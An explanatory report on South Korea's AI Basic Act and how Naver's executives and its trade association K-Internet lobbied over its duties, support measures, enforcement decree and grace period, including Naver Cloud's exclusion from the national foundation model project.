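# Naver's lobbying and stated positions on South Korea's AI Basic Act

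## What does the AI Basic Act require, and which duties reach Naver?

Naver runs South Korea's largest search portal, a big online shopping business and a cloud division. It also trains its own large language models, which write text in answer to a prompt. Naver says in Futurium's *AI for people*, a 2023 case study on a European Commission website, that the first of these models, HyperCLOVA, dates from May 2021 and has 205 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). HyperCLOVA X followed in August 2023. Naver promotes this work as "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should have AI built on its own language, data and values. In June 2024 it first issued the AI Safety Framework (ASF), its own rules for assessing and managing AI risk.

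Those rules are voluntary, while the binding ones come from South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as "AI Framework Act"), a law meant both to develop the country's AI and to make it trustworthy. Naver's executives have spoken about the law in their own names. The Korea Internet Corporations Association (K-Internet), a trade body, has spoken for members including Naver, Kakao, Coupang, Google Korea and Meta.

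The Act began as 20 bills, which a National Assembly subcommittee merged in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024. The vote was 260 to one, with three abstentions, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *New sweeping AI law leaves tech industry unsure, unprepared ahead of next month's enactment* (2025). The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026.

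The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) enforces the Act and writes its enforcement decree, which sets the thresholds, exceptions and procedures the Act leaves open. The decree took effect on the same day as the Act. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a revision followed on 20 July 2026 to match amendments the Assembly had passed in December 2025. MSIT has also issued guidelines, which are not legally binding but contain most of the practical detail.

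Much of the Act supports the AI industry rather than imposing duties on it. Chapter III has 17 articles on support, compared with six (Articles 31 to 36) on what businesses must do, according to the headings listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). The support covers research and development (Article 13), training data (15), small firms (17), skilled staff (21), expansion abroad (22), regional clusters (23) and data centres (25). The articles on training data and data centres are the most obviously relevant to a company that builds its own models. The revised decree also defines which AI products public bodies should consider first when they buy, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). ITIF, a US technology think tank, criticises this side of the law too, and its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists "rigid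 research and development (R&D) mandates" among the flaws the Assembly should fix.

### Why Naver is both developer and operator

The Act regulates two kinds of business. An AI developer builds and supplies AI. An AI-using operator offers products or services that run on a developer's AI. Someone who only uses such a service, such as a YouTuber who makes clips with OpenAI's Sora, is a user and has no duties. A newsletter on the Act's transparency rules from the law firm Shin & Kim gives HyperCLOVA and ChatGPT as examples of developers' systems.

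Naver also uses its models in services for the public, which makes it an operator too. The statute describes an operator as someone who uses AI that a developer has provided, so a strict reading would leave out a company that uses its own model. Under the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on impact assessment, *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (2026), a company that serves users with its own model is both developer and operator. Where Naver only supplies a model and another company runs the service, Naver is the developer and the other company is the operator.

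### The duties, article by article

Article 31 sets out the transparency duty, which has three parts. Users must get advance notice that a product or service runs on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video) or on high-impact AI, which the two-step test below defines. Generative AI output must carry a label. If the output could pass for real, as a deepfake does, users must be able to recognise the label clearly, so a hidden watermark is not enough. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough as long as the user also gets at least one notice in text or speech. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two exceptions: AI use that is already apparent, for instance from the product's name, and AI that a firm uses only for its internal business.

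Lawyers differ slightly on who must meet these duties. Andrew Eichen, in a 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, places the transparency duty on the operator alone. Shin & Kim, using the example of software that makes actors look younger, also place it on the software's developer. The difference doesn't affect services Naver runs itself, but it could matter for models Naver supplies to others.

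Article 32 covers high-performance AI, meaning AI trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and maintain a system for handling safety incidents. According to Eichen, the developer must notify MSIT of a covered incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, submit an initial response report within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days.

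Article 33 requires every AI business to review whether its AI is high-impact before offering an AI product or service. If the firm cannot tell, it can ask MSIT. Under the draft decree reproduced in MSIT's impact assessment guideline, the ministry has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by up to 30 more. A firm that disagrees with the answer has ten days to request a second review, this time with advice from an expert committee. Eichen notes that MSIT's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind courts.

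If the AI is high-impact, Article 34 applies and imposes the Act's heaviest duties. It requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI's results, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documents proving all of this, which the firm must keep for five years. The guidelines divide these duties by role. For example, the developer documents the training data and builds in an emergency stop, while the operator publishes how users can ask for an explanation and handles their complaints. An operator that has not materially changed the system can adopt much of what the developer has already done, but it remains responsible for its own human oversight and record-keeping. Naver would have both sets of duties for its own services.

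Article 35 requires only that a firm offering high-impact AI "make efforts" to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights before launch. Firms have an incentive to do so because public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have gone through such an assessment. Article 36 requires some foreign firms to appoint a representative in Korea, so it does not apply to Naver.

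### Investigations and fines

Under Article 40, MSIT can demand data and inspect a firm's premises when it suspects a breach of the labelling rules, Article 32 or Article 34. If it finds a breach, it can order the firm to stop or correct the practice. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), which is small for a company of Naver's size.

According to DLA Piper's summary, MSIT can fine a firm directly for failing to give advance notice, but a firm that leaves a label off its output is fined only if it ignores a corrective order. DLA Piper's list of duties that MSIT can investigate omits Articles 33 and 35. Skipping the prior review is still risky, because a firm that wrongly concludes its AI is not high-impact will probably also breach Article 34.

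During a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, MSIT generally defers investigations and fines, with exceptions for serious social harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The duties already apply. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* ("The unfamiliar name 'high-impact AI'"), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo (2026) writes that the government has postponed only the sanctions.

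### The two-step test for high-impact AI

Both steps come from the definition in Article 2. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), defines high-impact AI as systems that have "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights" and are used in a listed area.

Step one is the list. It has ten areas:

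- energy supply
- drinking water production
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigation or arrest
- decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- the main operation of transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service
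- the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school

The government can add more categories by decree. The category depends on where a firm uses the AI, not on the firm's industry. Lee gives the example of a car parts maker that falls into the hiring category because it screens job applicants with AI.

The second step is to assess how serious the effect is, which firms complain is vague. MSIT looks at the scale, gravity and frequency of the possible harm. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI BASIC ACT GUIDELINE COMMENTARY SERIES (3)* (2025), a commentary on the draft guideline, adds that an assessor should also weigh the system's benefits and social acceptability, which leaves plenty of room for judgement.

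In most areas, one factor is how far a human really decides. If a person with proper authority examines the AI's output and makes the final decision, the system generally falls outside the category. Lee compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in CVs and only helps the recruiter. The other scores and ranks applicants, in effect choosing who is rejected. The second tool stays in the category even if a manager signs off the ranking, unless the manager actually reviews it, and a process that consists only of an "approve" button may even be evidence that the review was a formality. Human review does not change the result in every area. For medical devices, Eichen explains, the result depends on the device's class under a separate law.

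Lee also advises firms to write down their reasoning when the answer is no. Without a record, a company cannot show that it did the review.

### Does HyperCLOVA reach 10^26 operations?

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total used in training. A common estimate of that total for a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For the 205-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA of 2021, that comes to about 1.2 × 10^12 operations per token, so the model would have needed about 81 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Training on one trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eightieth of the threshold.

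So the 2021 model almost certainly falls below the threshold. HyperCLOVA X and later models have to be assessed separately, using their own figures. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that no Korean or foreign model met the standard yet, though the government expected some to appear. Exceeding the threshold is not enough, because the decree also requires the model to use state-of-the-art technology and to be likely to have a wide and significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights.

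### Two Naver services as examples

The table compares CLOVA CareCall, a Naver service that phones older people living alone to ask how they are, with a search page on which HyperCLOVA X writes a short answer above the links. The comparison is an illustration, not an official finding.

| Article | Generative search answer | CareCall check-in call |
|---|---|---|
| 31, transparency | Applies | Applies, perhaps with the stricter rule for realistic voices |
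| 32, high-performance AI | Only if the model meets the 10^26 criteria | Same |
| 33, prior review | Applies | Applies |
| 34, high-impact duties | Unlikely | Open |
| 35, impact assessment | Unlikely | Open |

General web search is not one of the Act's listed areas, so the prior review of Naver's search answer should end at the first step, with a note kept on record. The transparency duty still applies. A notice on the screen is enough while the answer stays on Naver's page, but if users can download the answer as a file, the file itself needs a mark.

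CareCall is a harder case, even on transparency. In Naver's 2023 account, local government staff tell people when they sign up that the caller is an AI, and the system repeats this only when the conversation requires it. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the guidelines let voice services skip repeated notices when the user starts the service, but CareCall phones the user. Naver also designed the voice to sound friendly and sympathetic, and if it is hard to tell from a human one, the deepfake rule may apply. That rule requires the operator to consider the age and physical abilities of its main users. Stating at the start of each call that the caller is an AI would probably resolve both issues.

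CareCall may also count as high-impact AI. At step one, it is a borderline case for two listed areas, health care and decisions by public bodies. In 2023, more than 70 local governments and medical and welfare institutions were using it to check on about 15,000 households. At step two, the human role counts in Naver's favour. Staff receive what each person reports about sleep, meals and exercise, the system marks emergencies, and a person decides what to do. But if staff are short of time and look only at the marked calls, the software in practice decides who gets no visit, and someone could die if it misses an emergency. The classification therefore depends on how much of the unmarked material staff read, which may differ from one town to the next.

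If CareCall is high-impact, the Article 34 duties would probably fall on Naver rather than the town hall. In a similar example from MSIT's impact assessment guideline, a company sells schools a tool for grading pupils' essays. The company is the operator, the school is the user, and the pupil is the "affected person". An impact assessment would also be worth more to Naver than Article 35's mild wording suggests, because CareCall's customers include public bodies that must favour assessed products. CareCall was running before the Act took effect, and for such services MSIT recommends assessing the current version if the operator sees the need.

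## What did Naver's own executives ask lawmakers for?

Naver's executives asked lawmakers for graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train AI models), help with hiring and, while the Act was still a set of bills, laws to promote the industry. Most of these requests came from Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center until he joined the government in June 2025. There is no sign in the published accounts of their meetings with lawmakers that the executives raised the high-impact AI category, although it matters to Naver whether a service like CareCall falls under it.

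### Ha's two statements in 2024

Ha was already advising the government while he worked for Naver. The cover of his April 2024 slide deck, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* ("The great change brought by hyperscale AI and our response"), lists his Naver posts alongside public ones. He chaired the AI and data subcommittee of a presidential committee on digital government and sat on an MSIT committee on strategic technologies.

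The slides also indicate Ha's views on regulation. One lists the dangers of generative AI, including invented facts, fake news, new toxic chemicals and loss of control, and concludes that the biggest threat is to have no competitive AI. On another, about rules abroad, he begs his audience to think about the truth behind them. He presumably meant that countries write such rules with their own industries in mind, though he doesn't say so on the slide. The same slide lists two thresholds for regulating large models, 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order. South Korea later adopted the higher number, but no public evidence connects that choice to Ha.

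On 31 July 2024 Ha spoke about the planned law at a National Assembly seminar that the offices of one ruling-party and one opposition lawmaker had helped organise. According to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*, he called for a basic law and argued that competition in AI had shifted from companies to nations. He did not want the Assembly to rush the basic law, because a good one would probably take a long time. If so, he said, the Assembly should quickly pass two separate laws, one to promote the AI industry and one to spread AI literacy.

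Four weeks later, Ha gave an interview to MLex, a regulatory news service. According to the public summary of *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says* (2024), he recommends that the government and parliament focus on lower-level laws to promote the industry and educate users, "rather than spending time and energy" on an all-encompassing basic law.

In both statements, Ha wanted the same two narrow laws soon. In July he still wanted the basic law but saw the narrow laws as a way to avoid waiting for it, while by late August he saw the basic law as a distraction from them. This looks more like a change of emphasis than a reversal, because he had already predicted in July that the basic law would be slow. The August wording is also MLex's paraphrase, and its "rather than" may be sharper than what Ha said.

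The August version would have suited Naver better, because a promotion law and a literacy law would presumably have brought the subsidies without the duties now in Articles 31 to 35. Ha misjudged how quickly the Assembly would act. It passed the whole law four months after the interview, and the support chapter contains much of what he wanted from a promotion law.

In September 2024 Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, appeared as an expert before the National Assembly's science committee and argued for a minimal set of standards, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone from Naver spoke there.

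### February 2025: chips and people

Naver's requests became much more specific after the Act passed. On 18 February 2025, Ha spoke at a supplementary budget meeting held by the Democratic Party, then in opposition. Asia Business Daily's *Democrats Focus Intensely on 'AI Support Measures' at Supplementary Budget Meeting* reported that he said the country should secure about 50,000 AI chips by 2026 and around 500,000 by 2030. The count included neural processing units, a type of AI chip that Korean firms make. Ha wanted these units as a hedge in case the best GPUs became difficult to import.

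He also thought the state should give a few companies large quantities of chips instead of giving many companies a little, and that the resulting models should be open source. This would favour firms that can already train large models, such as Naver, but the open-source condition would give everyone else access to the models. At the same meeting, a manager from SK Telecom, a rival developer, asked for free GPUs on condition that the recipients build language models for which there is demand.

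Ha thought the talent problem was more about pay than training. He estimated that one of the world's top ten companies would pay a salary of about 700 million won (roughly $490,000), and that half of that would be enough in Korea, given the cost of living. He proposed that the company pay 150 million won and the university and the government add 70 to 80 million each, for a total of about 300 million, slightly less than half.

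The next day ten members of the Assembly's science committee visited Naver's headquarters and met Ha and Naver's chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, who had just been to the AI summit in Paris. According to Asia Business Daily's *On-site Visit to Naver 1784 on the 19th*, Choi said governments were competing fiercely to protect their own companies. She mentioned US Vice President J.D. Vance's complaint that rules such as the EU's AI Act burden American firms, and China's support for its own. Then she asked the lawmakers to pay attention to promoting the AI industry.

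The more detailed requests come second-hand from the lawmaker Kim Hyun, who briefed reporters afterwards. According to Asia Business Daily's *To Catch Up with AI, GPU and Talent Acquisition Are Essential*, Naver asked for wider financial support, including for GPUs, and for a careful look at how to train and attract talent. Kim also talked about military service exemptions, which are available to staff at small and medium-sized firms but restricted at large companies. A colleague of Kim's had proposed a law to widen them. Kim did not say whether Naver had asked for this change, though a company of its size would benefit.

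All 20 members of the committee, from four parties, responded that day by signing a statement of support for AI development. MLex's *South Korea parliament committee vows support for AI development in rare statement* (2025) treated the statement as significant at a time when President Yoon Suk Yeol was suspended and awaiting a ruling on impeachment. The members promised investment, quick budget measures and a revision of AI laws and regulations.

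### High-impact AI and the enforcement decree

That last promise leaves some doubt about what Naver said during the visit. Beforehand, Asia Business Daily's *Catch the China Deep Seek... Science and ICT Committee to Visit Naver1784* (2025) reported that the company would bring up "institutional improvement", which could mean changes to the Act or to unrelated rules. Choi's remark about Vance is the closest a Naver executive came to criticising AI regulation in these reports, and it concerned a foreign law and someone else's complaint.

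February 2025 was also early to argue about details, because MSIT did not publish its draft decree until September. In October, CCIA (2025), a US technology trade association, published comments asking for a clearer line between the duties of developers and deployers and objecting to parts of the draft on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments. It is unclear whether Naver filed its own comments, since firms can write to a ministry without publishing the letter.

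No public statement by Naver on high-impact AI from before January 2026 seems to be available. The reports of these meetings also contain no comments on compliance costs from Choi, Naver Cloud's chief executive Kim Yu-won or Naver's policy staff. Six days after the visit, K-Internet's chairman asked the same committee for a grace period of two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. But K-Internet also represents Google Korea and Meta, so its requests are not evidence of Naver's own priorities.

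Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that Naver was happy to leave the complaints to its association while it asked for money, and that it did not think the duties would cost much, with fines capped at 30 million won.

### Sovereign AI as an argument and as a business

The requests for chips were based on the idea of sovereign AI. Ha argued in slides that a model trained mostly on English-language material picks up the values and assumptions in it. Korean users see its output every day, such as a map label that reads "Sea of Japan" where Koreans write "East Sea". The text they then write becomes training data for the next model, which reinforces the bias. At the July 2024 seminar, Ha extended this argument to the Middle East, South-East Asia and Africa, where people worry that a generation brought up on American AI might lose its regional identity.

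A second argument concerns supply. Ha wanted Korean chips included because a country that relies on foreign models or chips can lose access to them.

Naver also sells sovereign AI. Ha told MLex in 2024 that the company was promoting it as a business model and had already won contracts from countries worried about depending on the superpowers. When founder Lee Hae-jin returned as chairman in March 2025, he promised to build strong sovereign AI to counter the big global technology firms, according to KED Global's *Naver to build sovereign AI, says founder Lee after return* (2025). In July 2026 Naver announced a $10 billion expansion of its "sovereign AI infrastructure". The investment firm Brookfield is to put in up to $9 billion and the US chipmaker Nvidia $1 billion, with Naver covering the rest.

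The argument still has merit, because models do absorb the slant of their training data and chips are subject to export controls. But it supports having a good Korean model, and doesn't settle whether Naver should build it or how much the state should pay. The argument is also harder to make abroad, because a country that buys its AI from Naver has swapped one foreign supplier for another. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X* addresses this by defining sovereign AI as infrastructure and models that the country or company using them can fully own and control. Who built the model matters less under that definition, but the Korean government turned out to have a stricter one.

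### The state's foundation model project

On 4 August 2025 MSIT chose five consortia to build large models with Korean technology. Naver Cloud led one, and Upstage (a start-up), SK Telecom, NC AI (the AI arm of the games company NC) and LG AI Research led the others. The Korea Times (2025) reported that together they were to receive 200 billion won (about $140 million) in support. The state lent GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG. Naver Cloud and SK Telecom had won a separate tender to supply GPUs for the project in which they were competing.

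The design is close to what Ha asked for in February, with chips concentrated on a few firms that open their models to others. By August he was the president's AI secretary. But SK Telecom had wanted something similar, so the resemblance does not prove the idea came from Naver.

Naver Cloud spent five months in the national AI foundation model project. On 15 January 2026, a week before the Act took effect, MSIT dropped it for failing the originality requirement, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). It failed because its entry, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Qwen, the open-source model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder converts pictures or sound into numbers that the language model can process. Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that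 Naver Cloud acknowledged using the encoder and that the model had passed the benchmark tests.

MSIT's guidance required a domestic model that its makers had designed and trained themselves, not a foreign model with some further training, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The ministry accepted that the encoder's licence was not a problem, but it objected to the use of the encoder's weights (its parameters). Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team could start from open-source code if it wiped the weights and retrained the component on its own data, but Naver had used the weights as they were.

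Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played only a minor part. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the evaluation was already under way by then and that MSIT did not consider the explanation. Ryu added that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked in advance whether it could use the encoder.

Naver's defence is not very convincing. Its consortium had set out to build an "omni" model, a single system that handles text, images and sound, and the encoders are hard to dismiss as a detail in such a model. But MSIT promised more detailed guidelines on the "from scratch" rule for the next round, which suggests that the first version could have been clearer. Naver's model might well have passed under the looser definition of ownership and control, since anyone can keep and modify a copy of an open-source encoder.

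Naver Cloud accepted the decision and declined to reapply. In September 2026, a consortium it led beat SK Telecom to win a separate MSIT project for a sovereign cybersecurity model. The government is lending up to 256 GPUs for ten months, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026), and Naver Cloud is contributing 4,000 of its own. Money Today (2026) reported that in August 2026 MSIT was considering a major restructuring of the original project because Korean models were still well behind the world's best.

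### Ha's move into government

President Lee Jae-myung named Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI on 15 June 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea names inaugural senior secretary for AI*, 2025). BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary* linked the appointment to the government's pledge to secure 50,000 GPUs, the number Ha had proposed on Naver's behalf four months earlier.

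He left in spring 2026 to run for parliament in Busan and lost. On 31 August he came back as standing vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, a minister-level post under the president, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). He still held the post on 6 November, when he spoke about centring further AI legislation on the AI Basic Act at a committee meeting, as Cho Byeo-ri (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"* ("Vice-chair Ha: more consistent legislation across ministries, centred on the AI Basic Act").

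Ha and Han Seong-sook are both former Naver executives in government. The president nominated Han, once Naver's chief executive, as prime minister in June 2026. Edaily's *국가 AI전략 중심축 '네이버 사단'이 떴다* (2026) described a "Naver division" at the core of national AI strategy.

The conflict-of-interest criticism of Ha, however, was about his shares in the start-up Upstage. In 2021, while at Naver and with its approval, he advised Upstage on AI education and received 10,000 shares at their face value of 100 won each. He would own all of them outright only after six years. When he entered government, he put the 5,556 shares he owned outright into a blind trust and sold the other 4,444 back to Upstage's chief executive at face value, about $300 in total. During the Busan campaign, some opposition figures suspected that the chief executive was only holding the 4,444 shares for him. Edaily's *하정우 논란 다시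 보니…'7명 스타트업' 시절 일을 현재 잣대로 재단했나* (2026) also lists an allegation that a public investment fund had favoured Upstage.

Upstage replied that the shareholder agreement required the sale and that it could use the returned shares only to recruit and reward staff, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage*. Ha's campaign called the allegations groundless and threatened legal action. The agreement is a good answer on the 4,444 shares but is less relevant to the rest, because a blind trust hides later trades from the owner, but Ha knew which shares had gone in.

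There seems to be no comparable criticism about Naver shares. The foundation model project also offers little evidence that Ha's old employer got special treatment, since MSIT dropped Naver Cloud while he was the president's AI secretary. Upstage stayed in, as did LG AI Research, which had once employed Bae Kyung-hoon, by then the minister in charge. LG's team had the highest score. Ten outside specialists and 49 test users provided part of that score, which limits how much a minister or a presidential secretary could have influenced it.

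## What did Naver's trade association want changed or delayed, and what did the government concede?

K-Internet wanted the National Assembly to amend the Act's regulatory articles, and later wanted it to delay them by up to three years. The government refused to delay the duties, but it softened some of them through the enforcement decree and deferred fines and most investigations for at least a year.

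### Whose views K-Internet represents

Naver has held a leading role in K-Internet, which dates from 2000. Until March 2021, the association's president always came from a member company. The last such president was Han Seong-sook, then Naver's chief executive and now prime minister. Han's successor, Park Sung-ho, came from the association's staff and was its first full-time president in 20 years, as Buaeri reported in *KIPA Appoints Park Seong-ho as New Secretary-General and Association President*.

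Foreign firms also vote on the association's board. In December 2023, its 11 voting vice-chair companies included Google Korea, Netflix, Meta and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google Korea Returns as Vice Chairman Member of Korea Internet Corporations Association*. It is unclear whether Naver holds one of the other seven seats. Google gave up an earlier seat in 2013 after a backlash over the export of Korean map data and conflicts with local firms. Naver runs its own map service, so the members' interests can clash directly.

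They can clash over AI too. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) reports that Korean companies complained the Act would burden them more than their foreign competitors. K-Internet has Google and Meta on its board, so it can hardly campaign on that complaint, but it can ask for lighter duties for everyone, and it did. Its requests are therefore good evidence of what would have helped Naver, but they don't prove that Naver agreed with each one or thought it important.

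### From amendment to postponement

K-Internet's research institute published its criticism on 31 December 2024, five days after the Act passed, in an issue paper, "Promotion Laws That Block Industry: The Paradox of the AI Basic Act". According to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the institute argued that vague definitions and heavy paperwork would slow product launches, and that the Act offered too little technical and financial support. It also warned that South Korea was copying the EU's restrictive approach while the United States and Japan left firms more freedom. It proposed promptly reviewing and amending the provisions it considered harmful.

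By 25 February 2025 the association wanted the Act's regulations delayed. Park told the Assembly's science committee that the parts promoting the industry should take effect first, with the regulatory parts phased in after a grace period of two to three years. He argued that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, so starting with the regulations could burden the whole industry. His point about timing was fair, because the EU's rules for high-risk AI were still not in force when the Korean duties began in January 2026.

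Oh Byoung-il, a digital rights campaigner, rejected putting promotion first in an article for APC, an international network of civil society groups. Oh pointed out that public institutions and companies already used AI to screen job applicants, and that the police had reportedly finished testing cameras meant to identify and track people and predict crimes. On this view, a delay would leave people unprotected against existing harms. That is a strong argument against delaying the high-impact duties, which cover hiring, but a much weaker one against delaying the labelling of harmless videos.

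The Assembly soon had a bill close to what Park wanted. On 17 April 2025, lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party proposed delaying Articles 31 to 35 by three years, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The support chapter would still have started on time. Hwang feared that regulating too early would make the country miss its chance to become an AI power. The bill did not pass before the duties took effect.

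Six days after Hwang's proposal, Park presented K-Internet's annual white paper on internet regulation at a press conference. He called for a three-year postponement and said he had argued for one before. But according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*, he would have welcomed a delay but doubted that "postponement alone is the best solution". The government was still collecting opinions on the decree, and he wanted to see the draft before judging it. In the meantime, the association would ask for exceptions and a clearer scope. These requests were sensible because a delay alone would have left the vague wording in place until 2029.

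### The meaning of "high-impact"

K-Internet objected in its paper that the Act had no specific standards for a "significant impact" on life, safety or basic rights, so a firm could not tell early in development whether its product would be covered. Park warned in his testimony that the law might not keep up with the technology if the government wrote the details into lower-level rules or settled them through rounds of interpretation. It is hard to satisfy both concerns, because detailed standards are more predictable but take longer to change.

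The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) left most of the detail to guidelines and to its procedure for confirming whether a firm's AI is covered. The ministries responsible for each sector were to help settle the criteria, according to MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Mok points out that waiting up to 60 days for an answer could delay a company's launch. The definition was still unclear in July 2026, according to Seungmin Helen Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a US think tank.

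The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, also found the draft too vague about high-impact AI, but it wanted the government to clarify the category by widening it, for example to include software that reads emotions in workplaces and schools, which other countries prohibit. Industry and its critics could therefore both ask for clarification while wanting opposite results.

### Labels on AI output

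Park objected that labelling would spoil content that deceives nobody. At the press conference, he asked his audience to imagine a ten-second disclaimer in a short AI voice clip, or a large notice across a beautiful AI video. He did not think deepfakes justified labelling everything.

The government accepted much of this. It allowed hidden marks on ordinary output and made exceptions, and MSIT kept the option to add more exceptions as the technology changes. Park's video could therefore carry a hidden mark, unless viewers might mistake it for real footage. A realistic voice clip would still need an audible disclosure.

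Human rights lawyers, by contrast, think labels don't protect people enough. Seungmin Helen Lee cites xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a mark on such a picture, but that does little to protect the person in it. A separate law on sexual violence covers making and distributing these images.

### Investigations after a complaint

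Article 40 lets MSIT inspect a company on the basis of a report or complaint alone. The industry feared that a competitor could trigger an inspection with a false report. K-Internet's paper called the requirement for an inspection far too lenient compared with other laws, and Park asked the committee to ensure that inspections did not infringe companies' rights.

Two weeks before K-Internet's paper appeared, Park Jun-tae, a lawmaker from the then-ruling People Power Party, had already complained that the investigation powers were added only when the committee merged the bills, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*.

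MSIT first promised to use its investigation power as little as possible. By 21 April 2025 the government was saying it might ease the clause through the decree, as Asia Business Daily reported in *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. Park's press conference came two days later, so it cannot have caused the change, though his February testimony may have contributed. In September the ministry set out two grounds for not investigating: it already has enough evidence, or someone has complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that MSIT based both grounds on existing laws about inspections and petitions.

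The Human Rights Commission wanted these exceptions deleted because the Act does not authorise the decree to create them. This objection may be weaker than it seems, since Article 40 allows MSIT to investigate but doesn't require it to. But a written exception makes it easier for officials to dismiss a complaint.

### Naver's blogs and maps

Park's one example about Naver in the February testimony concerned platform competition rules that the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, was promoting, not the AI Basic Act. According to Asia Business Daily, he warned that if Naver's AI answered questions using Naver's own blogs or maps as sources, the rules might treat this as favouring its own services, and Naver might be unable to offer the feature.

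The concern matters to Naver because its search answers can draw on a large stock of its own content. But Articles 31 to 36 of the AI Basic Act do not limit which sources an AI may use. Park also warned that the platform rules could provoke US tariffs, an argument that would also suit the association's American members.

### How the delay became a grace period

For a while K-Internet seemed likely to get its delay. On 12 August 2025 the government appeared to be leaning towards suspending some or all of the duties and penalties for a few years, according to *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact* (Yoo, 2025). Businesses welcomed the idea but still worried about legal costs and wanted clearer rules.

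Less than a month later, MSIT rejected the call for a suspension. On 8 September it presented a draft decree to the National AI Strategy Committee and confirmed that the duties would start on time, with a grace period only for fines, according to *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025). The ministry had prepared the draft with a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts and held 74 meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. It is unclear whether any of the experts came from Naver or K-Internet.

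The government then conceded more. On 17 September MSIT set the grace period at a minimum of one year, during which it could still investigate firms and order corrections. At a parliamentary audit on 29 October, Hwang asked for start-ups to be spared investigations and fines for about three years. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that he was considering a grace period for investigations because start-ups felt great pressure from them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

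MSIT took formal comments on the draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days later it announced that it would keep the text largely as drafted, and it again refused to suspend the duties, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). But by the time the Act took effect in January, the grace period also covered investigations and corrective orders, except in very serious cases. Shin & Kim's summary of the final terms mentions no limit on company size, so Naver benefits from relief that Hwang and Bae had justified by the needs of start-ups.

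In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean support organisation, 98% of 101 AI start-ups were not ready to comply. Naver has far more money and staff to do so. It probably benefits more from the pause in investigations and corrective orders than from the deferral of the fines, which are small, because an order could force it to change or stop a service.

### Civil society's objection

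Civil society groups, by contrast, had been lobbying for stricter rules. In April 2025 they asked MSIT to widen the high-impact category, add safeguards and let people they recommended take part in the drafting, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). When the November draft appeared, they called the regulation "virtually non-existent".

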